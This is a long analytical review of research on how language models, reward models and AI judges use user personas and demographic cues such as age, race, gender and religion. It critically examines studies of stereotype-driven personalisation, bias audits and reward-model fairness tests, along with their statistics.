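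Language models do not always revise their guesses this readily. In controlled synthetic conversations, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models inferred users' demographics from stereotypical cues, and that for several groups the inference persisted even after the user explicitly identified with a different group. An explicit statement therefore does not necessarily displace a guess, although this finding concerns statements about identity rather than preferences.

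People still disagree about users who have stated no preference. With the invented numbers, giving all of these 72-year-olds plain steps disappoints 30% of them, and giving them all commands disappoints 70%. If the two errors are equally bad, plain steps are the better choice. But giving a novice commands may be the worse error, because an expert can skim an explanation while a novice may be unable to use a bare command. If it is five times as bad, plain steps are the better choice for any group in which more than one user in six wants them. If 20% of 24-year-olds want them, plain steps are the best default at both ages, and the scorer doesn't need to use age.

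The starting guess is open to objection even if it accurately reflects the group's preferences. Bayes' rule applies to race in the same way as age, so a chatbot following it could also steer Black users toward mostly Black neighbourhoods if enough of them preferred to live there. Kantharuban and colleagues consider it dangerous to infer unspoken preferences even partly from race, especially for major decisions such as where to live or study.

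### Different cues for the same identity

The starting-guess argument also assumes that a model has a reasonably stable estimate of what a group wants. In practice, a model may learn about a user's group from a direct statement, a name, a dialect or earlier conversations. If a cue carried no information except about group membership, a weaker cue should have a similar but smaller effect. Suppose there are two groups, in which a share *a* and a share *b* of people want plain steps, and let *p* be the probability that a user with a given cue belongs to the first group. The best guess is then

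$$P(\text{plain}\mid\text{cue}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

If two cues point to different groups with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the guesses based on them differ by $(p_1-p_2)(a-b)$. Less reliable cues shrink this difference but cannot reverse it, as long as each cue still makes its intended group more likely.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two smaller models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signalled the user's race or gender through names, dialect, earlier dialogue or an explicit label. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users than for white users, while others led to less favourable ones. The correct answers did not depend on race or gender, so even a consistent difference would have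 been a bias.

For each prompt, they also measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. The average correlation between these shifts was about 0.66 when different types of cue signalled the same racial group, compared with about 0.98 when the same type of cue signalled different groups. The form of the cue thus affected the pattern of answers more than the group it signalled did. Part of the 0.98 may come from adding similar text to the prompt, as with the placebo personas. A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias, because a uniform gap between the groups wouldn't lower it.

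Names signal more than group membership, so *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) recommends treating the effect of a name as a response to everything it signals. It also cites evidence that direct mentions of race can trigger safeguards that mask a model's usual behaviour. These factors may explain a reversal, but they don't support treating the model's answer as an estimate of what the group wants.

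Weeber and colleagues compared six cues in seven language models and found that the choice of cue mattered a great deal when they tested for differences between demographic groups. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20, real conversation histories in nine, and names in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) in one. They also reported correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, which seem to suggest that the choice matters little. But they correlated the answers themselves rather than the changes from a baseline, so much of the agreement may reflect the questions.

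They suggest that a model may take an explicit statement to mean that the user wants a personalised answer, even if the statement is irrelevant to the question. The statement also came later in the prompt than the system instructions, which may have strengthened its effect. Persona tests that state an attribute outright may therefore overestimate how strongly a model would respond if it knew the same user only from past conversations.

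When users' ages were explicit, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users. Weeber and colleagues think the models may have assumed that older people have more experience. But according to Tonneau and colleagues, the collection that the salary questions come from already provides every legitimate determinant of pay, including work experience. A model has no reason to guess a user's experience from their age when the prompt already states it.

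### Useful options that are left out

A user who dislikes a tailored answer can ask for something else, but only if they know what is missing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how often 13 language models left out useful options. They combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice, pooled the options that the models suggested across all personas, and had a language model mark which of them would be useful to each persona. The main measure was recall, the share of these useful options that a model's answers included:

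$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{useful options recommended}}{\text{all useful options}}$$

Adding a profile lowered GPT-5.4's recall from 87.4% to 34.2%. Across all the models, recall was 71–87% without a profile and 34–53% with one. These drops are hard to reconcile with a regression in the same paper, where the estimated effect of a profile is only −0.055, a drop of 5.5 percentage points if recall is measured from 0 to 1. The profiles also included health, emotions and stated preferences, so the fall in recall cannot be attributed to demographics alone.

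A case study looked at how individual attributes affected answers to one question about common kinds of side income. The models steered personas aged 22 or under toward online surveys and other small digital tasks, and omitted professional work more often. They steered women toward crafts and freelance photography. Personas in poor physical health were less likely to see better-paid options such as consulting. An older student with business experience who received only the survey suggestions might never realise that they were based on a wrong inference.

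The case study is weaker evidence than its examples suggest. It tested 42 options at the 5% significance level, so we would expect about two significant differences per attribute by chance. Each synthetic profile's age also had to fit its education and profession, so some apparent effects of age may come from those instead. And the study compared how often each option appeared, regardless of whether it would have been useful.

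Wang, Wu and colleagues do not consider every such change harmful, since a shorter list may suit a user better. Human reviewers agreed with about 84% of the useful-option labels they checked. But the labels also depend on the persona. If the labelling model treated consulting as unsuitable for someone in poor health, it would not label consulting as useful for that persona, and leaving it out would not lower the recall score.

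## Do reward models follow the preferences a persona states?

The disagreement over using age or race mostly concerns users who have not said what kind of answer they want. When a persona states a preference, a reward model or judge should generally follow it. But a system may make no use of the statement, in which case anything that looks like personalisation must have another source.

Ghate and colleagues directly tested whether trained reward models and AI judges follow the preferences a persona states. Their user profiles describe what each user believes and how they like answers to be written, but not their age, gender or race.

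### Finding the relevant lines in a long profile

To build the profiles, Ghate and colleagues started with about 94,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Ten of the survey's questions place a person on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. They identified 18 combinations of values on these scales, chose one respondent for each, and used that person's answers for the 200 or so value statements in the profile. They then paired each set of statements with all 16 combinations of the four style preferences (length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth), giving 288 invented users.

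For each of 24 survey questions, the researchers found a related question that someone had asked a chatbot, such as "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite survey answers without mentioning the survey. The researchers then prompted it to rewrite each reply in opposing styles. Long replies averaged 218 words and short ones 49. Three annotators rated 200 of the replies and accepted nearly all of them.

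The test combines each user with each question and uses six pairs of replies per style dimension. In two pairs the replies differ only in the values they reflect, and in two they differ only in style. In the fifth pair, one reply suits the user in both values and style, and the other suits them in neither. In the sixth, one reply matches only the user's values and the other matches only their preferred style. The whole test has 165,888 comparisons. It was run on four AI judges (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two trained reward models from the Skywork family.

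The best system's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with the full one. Because the researchers balanced the pairs, a system that ignored the user should score about 50%. The 42% score therefore suggests that the best system's default preferences conflicted with the labels more often than they matched them. Without a profile, the six systems leaned towards secular replies, and several favoured cold, difficult prose. Adding only the values or only the style preferences raised accuracy by about 12% overall, and adding both raised it further.

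These gains are good evidence that the systems use the stated style preferences, because every set of values occurs with every style. A model might infer from the 200 statements that a user is poor and religious, but that wouldn't help it predict whether the user wants long or short replies.

The evidence on how far the systems fall short is weaker. Ghate and colleagues compare the 75% with an accuracy of over 99% when the prompt contains only the relevant preferences, and conclude that current systems struggle to pick those out of a full profile. But when building the benchmark, they kept only the questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly when given the relevant preferences alone, which guaranteed it near-perfect accuracy in that condition. GPT-4.1 was not among the six systems in the main test, so part of the 25-point gap may come from comparing a strong model with weaker ones.

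Some errors look like failures to find the relevant line in the profile. According to one user's profile, God was not important in their life, but they valued traditional norms for children. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the reply that affirmed faith. When prompted to reason step by step about the profile first, it cited the line about God and chose the reply that acknowledged secular alternatives. Such reasoning raised its accuracy by 5–6% when the profile included values, and Qwen's by 2–4%, but did not help Llama or Gemini.

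An overall accuracy of 75% is also weak evidence of which preferences a system used. Suppose the instructions give values priority over style. A scorer that judged values perfectly and ignored style would be right on the four pairs in which the values differ and on half of the other two, for an accuracy of 83%. A scorer that judged style perfectly and ignored values would be right on both style-only pairs, half of the value-only pairs, and the pair where values and style agree, but wrong on the pair where they conflict, for an accuracy of 67%. A score of 75% could come from a scorer that judges values fairly well, or from one that judges style well and also uses values a little.

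### When values and style point to different responses

In the conflict pairs, the six systems chose the reply in the user's preferred style more often than the one with the user's values when the prompt did not say which mattered more. The average gap was 33 percentage points, which means they chose the preferred style about 66% of the time. The gap was largest, at 47 points, for Skywork-Qwen-3-8B, one of the trained reward models. Ghate and colleagues suspected that the number of value statements might distort the comparison, but the systems still chose style more often when the test was repeated with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value.

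They interpret this as a bias for style over substance, in line with earlier work on AI judges. The wording of the profiles suggests another explanation, that the systems may follow explicit requests more readily than they draw inferences. "They prefer warm, friendly responses" tells the system how to answer, whereas "God is not important in my life" is a fact about the user, from which the system has to infer what they would like to read. Putting explicit requests first would be right for the 72-year-old who asks for terse commands. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because every style line is a request and every value line is a statement about the respondent.

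Choosing style may also not be a mistake here. In this condition, the reply that matches the user's values is labeled correct, but only as a convention for breaking ties. The profile doesn't indicate that a user who wants short answers would accept a long one because it agrees with them about religion.

### What a high score without the profile measures

Real users rarely provide a clear list of their preferences. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark from an existing collection of personal questions, each with about five criteria that a good answer for that user should meet. For a question about a problem at work, one criterion was advice on communicating with a supervisor. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair from prompts that included the criteria, with instructions to meet them in one response and avoid meeting them in the other.

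Five annotators then rated all 5,660 responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the range of average ratings across the benchmark's three subject areas (arts, lifestyle and society).

| | Response that meets the user's criteria | Response that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
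| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the responses in a pair are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The difference in personal fit is by far the largest, but the rejected responses also scored between 0.3 and 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so a scorer that measured only general quality would often pick the right one. The annotators could see the user's criteria when they rated general quality, which may have lowered their ratings of responses that missed the criteria. If so, the real difference in quality is smaller.

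Reward models could also identify the preferred response from its writing style. Simple classifiers given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", or only features such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred response with 61–65% accuracy. Unlike off-the-shelf reward models, however, these classifiers were trained on other pairs from the benchmark. When another language model paraphrased every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that they relied mainly on content.

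The model that wrote the benchmark's responses also achieved the top score, 75.94%, without seeing the user's profile. The best of the trained reward models, InternLM2-7B, reached 74.95% in its strongest subject area. These scores measure how often a system given no information about a user still prefers the response that suits that user. Because the systems received no persona, the scores cannot show whether they would follow one. A reward model that follows every stated preference could get the same score as one that ignores them all. Nor is a high score evidence of stereotype matching, except where the question reveals the user's group.

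Unlike the preference-reversal datasets described earlier, the benchmark never reuses a pair of responses with a second user who has the opposite preference, so a system could score above 50% without seeing the profile.

The raw profiles that Ma and colleagues added were lists of past questions, which contain hardly any stated preferences, so the resulting drop in accuracy does not show that reward models ignore such preferences. When Gemini-3-Flash received the user's true criteria along with the profile, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.1%. The test was easy because Gemini-3-Flash had written the responses from those criteria, but it does show that a strong judge can apply a short, explicit list of wishes almost without error. GPT-4.1's success with the relevant preferences in the benchmark of Ghate and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Both results come from large AI judges,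 so they do not show whether a trained reward model would do as well.

Training on profiles did not reliably solve the problem. Ma and colleagues trained reward models by five methods on a different dataset, with and without a summary of each user. The summary improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, but in only five of 15 for models built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The highest accuracy, 71.15%, came from a 3B model without the summary. This comparison may understate how much knowing the user helps because, according to the appendix, some of the models without a summary still received other information about the user.

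### The right profile or any profile

Even when adding a profile changes a system's choices, the change may have little to do with the user it describes. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of having the right profile from the effect of having any profile. They took 1,000 questions from the logs of a widely used Chinese AI assistant and described each user by seven facts: age group, stage of life (such as student or retired), region, schooling, price of phone, how heavily they used AI, and how often and how favourably they rated its answers. None of these facts specifies what the user wants from an answer. A short persona card put the facts into words, describing one user, for example, as a well-educated adult in a major city with an expensive phone who tended to be critical of responses.

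Seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered every question twice, once with the card and once without. A reward model then compared the two responses. It reads both together and outputs the probability that the user would prefer one to the other, unlike the reward models in earlier examples. It was trained on cases where a user had asked the assistant to try again, on the assumption that the user liked the new response better.

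When the reward model saw no profile, it preferred the response written without the card in 62.5% of comparisons. When it saw the user's true profile, this fell to 54.8%. When it saw a scrambled profile instead, 57% of that shift disappeared. In percentage points,

$$62.5 - 54.8 = 7.7, \qquad 0.57 \times 7.7 \approx 4.4, \qquad 7.7 - 4.4 = 3.3.$$

About 4.4 points of the shift thus depended on using the right profile, and about 3.3 points appeared even with somebody else's. With a scrambled profile, the reward model would have preferred the response written without the card about 59.2% of the time. Hong and colleagues attribute the shift to matching the profile to the user rather than to the presence of profile text, but by their own figures matching accounts for a little over half of it.

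The division is only approximate. A randomly chosen profile will often share some facts with the true one, such as living in a big city, so some of the 3.3 points may reflect accidental matches. A wrong profile can also mislead the reward model, which would inflate the 4.4 points. The 3.3 points may also come from something more specific than extra text. Perhaps any real profile, even the wrong one, makes a response written for a particular person look more suitable. On a separate set of 800 pairs, Hong and colleagues gave the reward model a placebo profile with no meaningful content, and its accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. This suggests that text alone has little effect, although accuracy is a different measure from the share of personalised responses preferred.

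The balance also varied with users' rating habits. Matching the right profile accounted for 66% of the effect for expressive users, who had rated at least five responses in the past month with a mixture of likes and dislikes. For silent users, who rarely rated anything, it accounted for only 34%, and the remaining 66% persisted with a scrambled profile. One likely reason is that silent users' profiles contain less information about them. Silent users and those who rated only occasionally made up 65.6% of the sample, so the overall average mostly describes people whose profiles contained little feedback.

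The reward model's preference for responses written without the card may be partly a preference for longer responses. Every assistant except GPT-5.5 tended to write shorter responses when it had the card, and the assistants that shortened their responses most also lost most often to their own unpersonalised versions (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven assistants). GPT-5.5 was also the only assistant whose personalised responses won in every group of users.

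### Using a profile without following a preference

The 4.4-point effect shows that the reward model was sensitive to the profile's content, but not that it understood what users wanted, because no user took part in the comparison. An assistant wrote a response with the profile in its prompt, and the reward model judged that response with the same profile in its own prompt. Suppose the profile describes a retired user in a small town. The assistant might give gentle, simple steps because it associates age with difficulty using computers, and the reward model might prefer those steps because of the same association. If the reward model were instead given the profile of a young student in a big city, it would favour those steps less. A shared stereotype could therefore produce the whole 4.4-point effect, even if the retired user would have liked a terse command.

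A check against users' real choices answers part of this objection. In the separate set of 800 pairs, users had chosen one of two responses or had asked for a new one. The true profile raised the reward model's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%, so it carried information about what these users preferred. Hong and colleagues also tested 18 AI judges, and the profile improved the overall accuracy of 17 of them. Almost all the benefit came from the 200 pairs in which the better response suited the user's preferred style. On those pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, and the average gain across all 19 systems was 10.7 points. On pairs that depended on recognising the user's situation or underlying need, the profile made little difference on average or slightly reduced accuracy.

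Human annotators who saw the dialogue but no profile agreed with the users' choices 82.7% of the time overall and 80.7% of the time on the style pairs. The reward model needed the profile to reach that level. Much of what the profile supplied must therefore have been available in the conversation, where a user's wording and earlier requests can show what they like.

A more accurate reward model may still be relying on group averages, such as a tendency of heavy AI users to prefer brief responses. To find the source of the effect, Hong and colleagues reversed parts of the profile. Reversing all seven facts changed accuracy on the style pairs by 17.4 points. Changing only the user's expertise changed it by 11.0 points, while changing the region had essentially no effect. A stricter test of whether the reward model used technical proficiency in the right way found no significant effect, and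 the researchers caution that the model may not interpret every fact correctly.

These reversals narrow down which facts matter, but none of them tests what happens when a fact about the user conflicts with the user's request. The profiles contained no requests, so the reward model could improve only by inferring preferences from a user's background and habits. The profiles of Ghate and colleagues do contain requests, and the systems they tested used them, but those profiles gave no age, gender or race that could have conflicted with the requests. A system could therefore pass both tests and still give a gentle explanation to the 72-year-old who asks for commands.

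## Do scores change when only a demographic attribute changes?

The simplest way to test for the influence of race or gender is to change that attribute and leave the answer alone. Demir and colleagues did this with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model in their training experiment. For each pair of prompts in which race or gender should make no difference, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the assistant before reinforcement learning, then scored every answer under both prompts. They kept only answers without words such as "she" or "Black" that would have to change for the other group, so that the reward model scored identical text both times.

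| | Race (white minus Black) | Gender (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Average size of the change, ignoring direction | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average change for answers written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average change for answers written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

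The free constant could account for the result in the top row, which looks like plain discrimination. The bottom two rows matter more because they let us separate that constant from the part of the shift that depends on the answer.

### The own-prompt bonus

Suppose that changing the prompt from Black to white adds a constant *c* to every score, and that each answer also earns a bonus *b* under the prompt for which the assistant wrote it. An answer written for the white prompt gains the bonus when the prompt changes, and an answer written for the Black prompt loses it. The two averages are then

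$$c + b = 0.331, \qquad c - b = 0.153.$$

Adding the equations gives a constant of about 0.24, and subtracting them gives the bonus:

$$b = \frac{0.331 - 0.153}{2} \approx 0.09.$$

For gender, the constant is again about 0.24, and what Demir and colleagues call the own-prompt bonus is (0.379 − 0.088)/2, or about 0.15.

The constant cancels out in GRPO, their training method, but the bonus does not. Let A be an answer written for the white prompt and B an answer written for the Black prompt, and let *m* be the margin of A over B. On average,

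$$m(\text{white}) - m(\text{Black}) = \big[r(A \mid \text{white}) - r(A \mid \text{Black})\big] - \big[r(B \mid \text{white}) - r(B \mid \text{Black})\big] = 0.331 - 0.153 = 0.178.$$

This is the effect of an attribute swap on the margin, and it equals twice the bonus.

The effect is small in any single comparison. If A and B would otherwise tie, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 52% chance of being preferred under the white prompt and 48% under the Black prompt. For gender, the chances are 54% and 46%. But training applies this small bonus repeatedly. Before training, an answer outscored the other group's answer under its own prompt by an average of 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, the same size as the bonus. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training, the average margin was above 0.4 for each of the four groups. The two measurements aren't exactly comparable, because the later one includes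 answers that mention the group, with the group words swapped for the comparison.

### What the bonus may be rewarding

The audit shows that the reward model favours answers tailored to the prompt, but not that the tailoring is clichéd. Sample answers from an assistant that Demir and colleagues later trained against the same reward model suggest that it could include both clichés and useful advice. Asked about the role of a female change-management executive, the assistant described her as a champion of gender inclusion and credited women with better listening and stronger empathy. For a male executive, it described an ordinary management job. Asked about saving money, it directed a Black user to financial programmes run by Black-led organisations, which some users might welcome. Both questions came from the class in which the answers should not differ, so either kind of tailoring would count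 as bias under the audit's labels.

Some further evidence comes from three language models that rated the trained assistants' answers on four criteria, including whether the advice would stay the same if the group changed. Any answer that relied on a stereotype could receive only a low rating. Ordinary training lowered the ratings on all four criteria. However, the three models' agreement beyond chance was weak (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement), and an irrelevant remark about race or gender could also have lowered a rating.

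The audit also lacks a placebo, such as pairs of prompts that differ only in a house number. Text written for one prompt may tend to fit it better than a similar prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 0.09 or 0.15 is specific to race or gender. The evidence comes from one reward model and two attributes with two values each. In some prompts, the attribute belongs to someone the user is asking about, such as the executive, rather than to the user.

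### Should every user get the same score?

A more demanding standard would require equal scores for all users. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, call it state invariance. For an answer *y* to a question *q*, and any two user profiles $a_i$ and $a_j$, it requires

$$r(y \mid q, a_i) = r(y \mid q, a_j).$$

The profiles in this study describe psychology rather than demographics, but the test has the same form as a demographic audit. The study inferred psychological profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts and sorted them into six types, including an anxious, risk-averse type and a confident, ambitious one. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each of 127 questions without seeing a profile. Each of three reward models then scored every answer seven times, once with no profile and once with each type's profile placed before the question.

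The table gives the change from the condition without a profile, measured in standard deviations of the scores (Cohen's *d*).

| Reward model | Anxious type | Ambitious type | Range across all six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

Within each reward model, all six user types moved the score in the same direction, and for Skywork they moved it by almost the same amount. The two models differ mainly in whether a long profile in front of a question raises or lowers the score. Because the baseline had no profile, the effect of describing an anxious person can't be separated from the effect of adding a page of personality ratings. The table therefore doesn't support Harry and colleagues' conclusion that ArmoRM favours vulnerable users while Skywork penalises them,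 and that an assistant trained on one or the other would learn to prioritise or neglect such users.

The free constant is a deeper problem. Take any reward model that fails the test, and subtract from each of its scores the score that GPT-4o's answer $y_0$ receives under the same question and profile, written together as *x*:

$$r'(y \mid x) = r(y \mid x) - r(y_0 \mid x).$$

The new model gives GPT-4o's answer a score of 0 for every user, so it passes the test. But every margin is unchanged, so training that compares answers within a prompt would produce the same assistant. A reward model can therefore fail this test without treating any user worse, or pass it despite strong stereotypes.

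Even if scores under different prompts shared a scale, a personalised evaluator shouldn't aim for equal scores. Harry and colleagues compare the reward model to someone grading teachers, who should not mark a teacher down for having struggling students. That is sensible when the grader wants to know which teacher is better, but a personalised evaluator has to decide whether an answer suits a particular user. The researchers designed 50 of their questions so that anxious and confident users should receive different guidance on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend about bad behaviour. One fixed answer to such a question can't suit both users equally.

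The profile condition accounted for 22% to 60% of the variation in scores on the dilemmas, compared with 3% to 23% on the other 77 questions, which came from opinion surveys. The models may be more biased on the dilemmas, or their scores may have changed more there because the user's psychology was more relevant. To find out, a tester could score a reassuring answer and a brisk answer to the same dilemma, then check whether the margin between them shifts toward the reassuring one when the profile describes an anxious user. If the margin shifted in opposite directions for two reward models, that would show a real disagreement between them about what anxious users want.

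Such disagreements could come from the language models that developers build reward models on. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reward models built on different language models weigh agency (roughly, achievement and self-assertion) and communion (roughly, warmth and connection) differently, even when their preference data and training procedure are identical. Stereotypes often associate men with agency and women with communion, so a reward model's assumptions about gender may depend partly on which language model its developers chose.

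### Naming a group in the prompt

Elle avoided raw scores by asking a different question, whether naming a group makes a reward model's opinions more like those of its members. The test used multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. For each question *q* with a set of choices *C*, Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

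Here $\omega$ is one of the choices. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the shares stay the same. A tester can therefore safely compare the shares with and without a group in the prompt. Elle then measured how closely the shares matched the real answers of people in that group, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

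Naming the group made little difference. The effect sizes were 0.086 for a short self-description, 0.148 for an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and 0.064 for an answered survey question about the attribute. All three were statistically significant, but most of the reward models matched the group's opinions better when the prompt did not name the group.

That could mean the reward models made little use of the group, or that they used it badly. If naming a group moved a model's scores toward a stereotype that the group's members don't share, the match would stay the same or get worse. For three of the seven models, the match varied little across group prompts, which fits the first explanation better. The models were also old, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The reward model that Demir and colleagues tested is newer and scored full answers rather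 than survey options. Either difference might explain why its scores changed with the attribute.

### Stereotypes about the people in the text

A reward model can also favour a stereotype about someone other than the user. Elle tested for this with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. One question asks who planted a bomb after a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of the bombing. One version doesn't give enough information to tell, while the other adds that the Christian confessed. The reward model scores three answers (the Muslim, the Christian, or unknown), and Elle counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

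Two of the seven models, Beaver and DeBERTa, tended to choose the stereotyped answer, and Beaver never chose "unknown". The two Pythia models tended away from the stereotyped answer and often chose "unknown", which is right when the text doesn't settle the question but wrong when someone has confessed. UltraRM, Starling and LLM-Blender came closest to the correct answers. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

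UltraRM and LLM-Blender were among the better models on BBQ, but they preferred stereotypical continuations on StereoSet, another test that Elle used. StereoSet gives a sentence such as "He is an Arab from the Middle East" and three possible continuations: one stereotypical (he is probably a terrorist), one that goes against the stereotype (he is a pacifist), and one irrelevant (something about a dog). Unlike many BBQ questions, StereoSet items contain no fact that settles the answer, so a model can rely only on the associations it has learned.

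Beaver, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia model chose the irrelevant continuation about as often as each of the other two. This doesn't show that they are unbiased, because a reward model that doesn't score sensible sentences above absurd ones will look free of stereotypes on any test that counts only how often it prefers stereotypes.

Elle repeated the StereoSet test on five of the models with a demographic description before the text. LLM-Blender significantly favoured the stereotypical continuations in 92% of the comparisons and Beaver in 73%, while DeBERTa significantly favoured the anti-stereotypical ones in 72%. Elle concludes that the descriptions made the first two models more stereotyped and DeBERTa less so. But the paper gives two accounts of the statistical test. In one, the test compares stereotypical with anti-stereotypical choices only when a description is present, which would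 show which kind each model favoured but not whether the description caused that preference.

### When the answer reveals the group

The attribute can also appear in the answer. According to Demir and colleagues' summary of *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), reward models' preferences changed when a sentence such as "I am a woman." came before otherwise identical responses. Kumar and colleagues found the problem across several public preference datasets and regardless of the reward model's architecture.

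The meaning of the result depends on where the sentence appears. "I am a woman" describes the user when it comes before the question, acting as a very short persona, and describes the supposed writer when it comes before a response. A preference between two responses that differ only in this sentence is hard to defend, but it concerns the writer, so it doesn't show that the reward model would misjudge what a woman wants to read.

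Some developers also train image generators with reward models, which score the pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared the scores of matched pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Pictures of white people scored higher for the same prompt, whether it described something good or bad. When the researchers adjusted the generator to raise the score, the people in its pictures tended to become white. The researchers acknowledge that the pictures weren't perfect matches, so small differences in lighting or composition may have contributed to the gaps.

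In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) wrote the group into the answer more thoroughly, by instructing language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of a particular group. They then scored the answers. Answers given as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −6.94 for a Christian, −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. The gap of 0.90 between the non-religious and Buddhist answers corresponds to a 71% chance that the non-religious one is preferred. Answers given as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, below −5.57 for a man and −5.47 for a woman.

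Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models favour some groups' perspectives over others'. But a language model wrote these answers, not Buddhists or non-binary people. When asked to speak as a Buddhist, a model may produce a caricature, such as an answer about tax that quotes a proverb about suffering. If a reward model gave such answers low scores because they were caricatures, the researchers would have recorded this as a bias against Buddhists. The test would be more convincing with answers that members of each group had written or approved.

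### Agreement with real people in each group

The same study also used real preferences from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and more than 1,500 people around the world, who rated the responses and reported their age, religion, ethnicity and other attributes. Without giving the reward models a persona, Li and colleagues measured how often each of nine models ranked two responses in the same order as the person who had rated them. For each attribute, the table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, from the reward model with the smallest gap to the one with the largest.

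| Attribute | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Li and colleagues define the gap as the distance between the highest and lowest groups, which explains part of the difference between attributes. Even if a reward model treats everyone alike, this distance will usually be larger for ten religious groups than for three genders, and small groups add more random variation. One of the nine models, RISE-Judge, had a gap of 10.1 points between religious groups that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Another, from the Tulu family, had a gap of only 5.4 points between age groups that was highly significant. The p-values may be too small, because each participant contributed many comparisons and a test that treats them as independent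 overstates the evidence.

Some of the gaps are probably real, since most of the nine models had significant differences by location, ethnicity and religion. Li and colleagues suggest that the people who label preference data come disproportionately from certain regions. They also note that larger models seemed to treat groups more evenly, though the models also differed in training data. The gaps may also have a simpler explanation, because participants chose their own topics. If one group asked more questions with no clearly better answer, any reward model would agree with that group less often.

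Elle's survey data showed a similar unevenness, although the prompts named no group. The seven reward models differed widely in how well they matched people's opinions overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and showed almost no consistency for citizenship (0.05). The measure also depends on how far apart a model's scores are. A reward model that gives every option nearly the same score will match a group whose members are divided, because the measure treats near-equal scores as evenly divided opinions.

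A reward model can't apply a stereotype about a user's religion if the prompt doesn't reveal it, so low agreement with a religious group in that case is not stereotype matching. For a reward model that agrees less often with Muslim participants than with others, adding "I am Muslim" to the prompt could raise agreement if the model has learned what these participants prefer, or lower it further if the model has learned only a stereotype. Scoring the same PRISM responses with and without the attribute would show which happens.

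## Which persona attributes drive a judgment, and do they predict what people prefer?

Demographic information helped AI judges predict which responses PRISM participants preferred, but only a little. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) showed language models two PRISM responses and asked which one a particular participant would prefer. The persona listed nine facts about the participant: age, sex, race, religion, education, employment, marital status, country of birth and country of residence. They left out pairs that the participant had rated about equally.

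Dong and colleagues also gave the judges three tasks from other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, the best of the four judges on average. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which response the person preferred | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Which answer the person gave to a survey question | 57.5% | 63.5% |
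| Empathetic Conversation | Which essay about a news story the person wrote | 49.8% | 59.1% |
| Personal Reddit | Which of two Reddit texts the person wrote | – | 94.6% |

The paper attributes the scores without a persona to another model, Command R+, but they are probably GPT-4's, because the scores printed beside them are. The Reddit score is high because that dataset includes texts with clues about their authors, such as a memory of watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Only the PRISM task resembles what a reward model does, and on that task the nine facts raised accuracy by 4.3 points from 68.5%.

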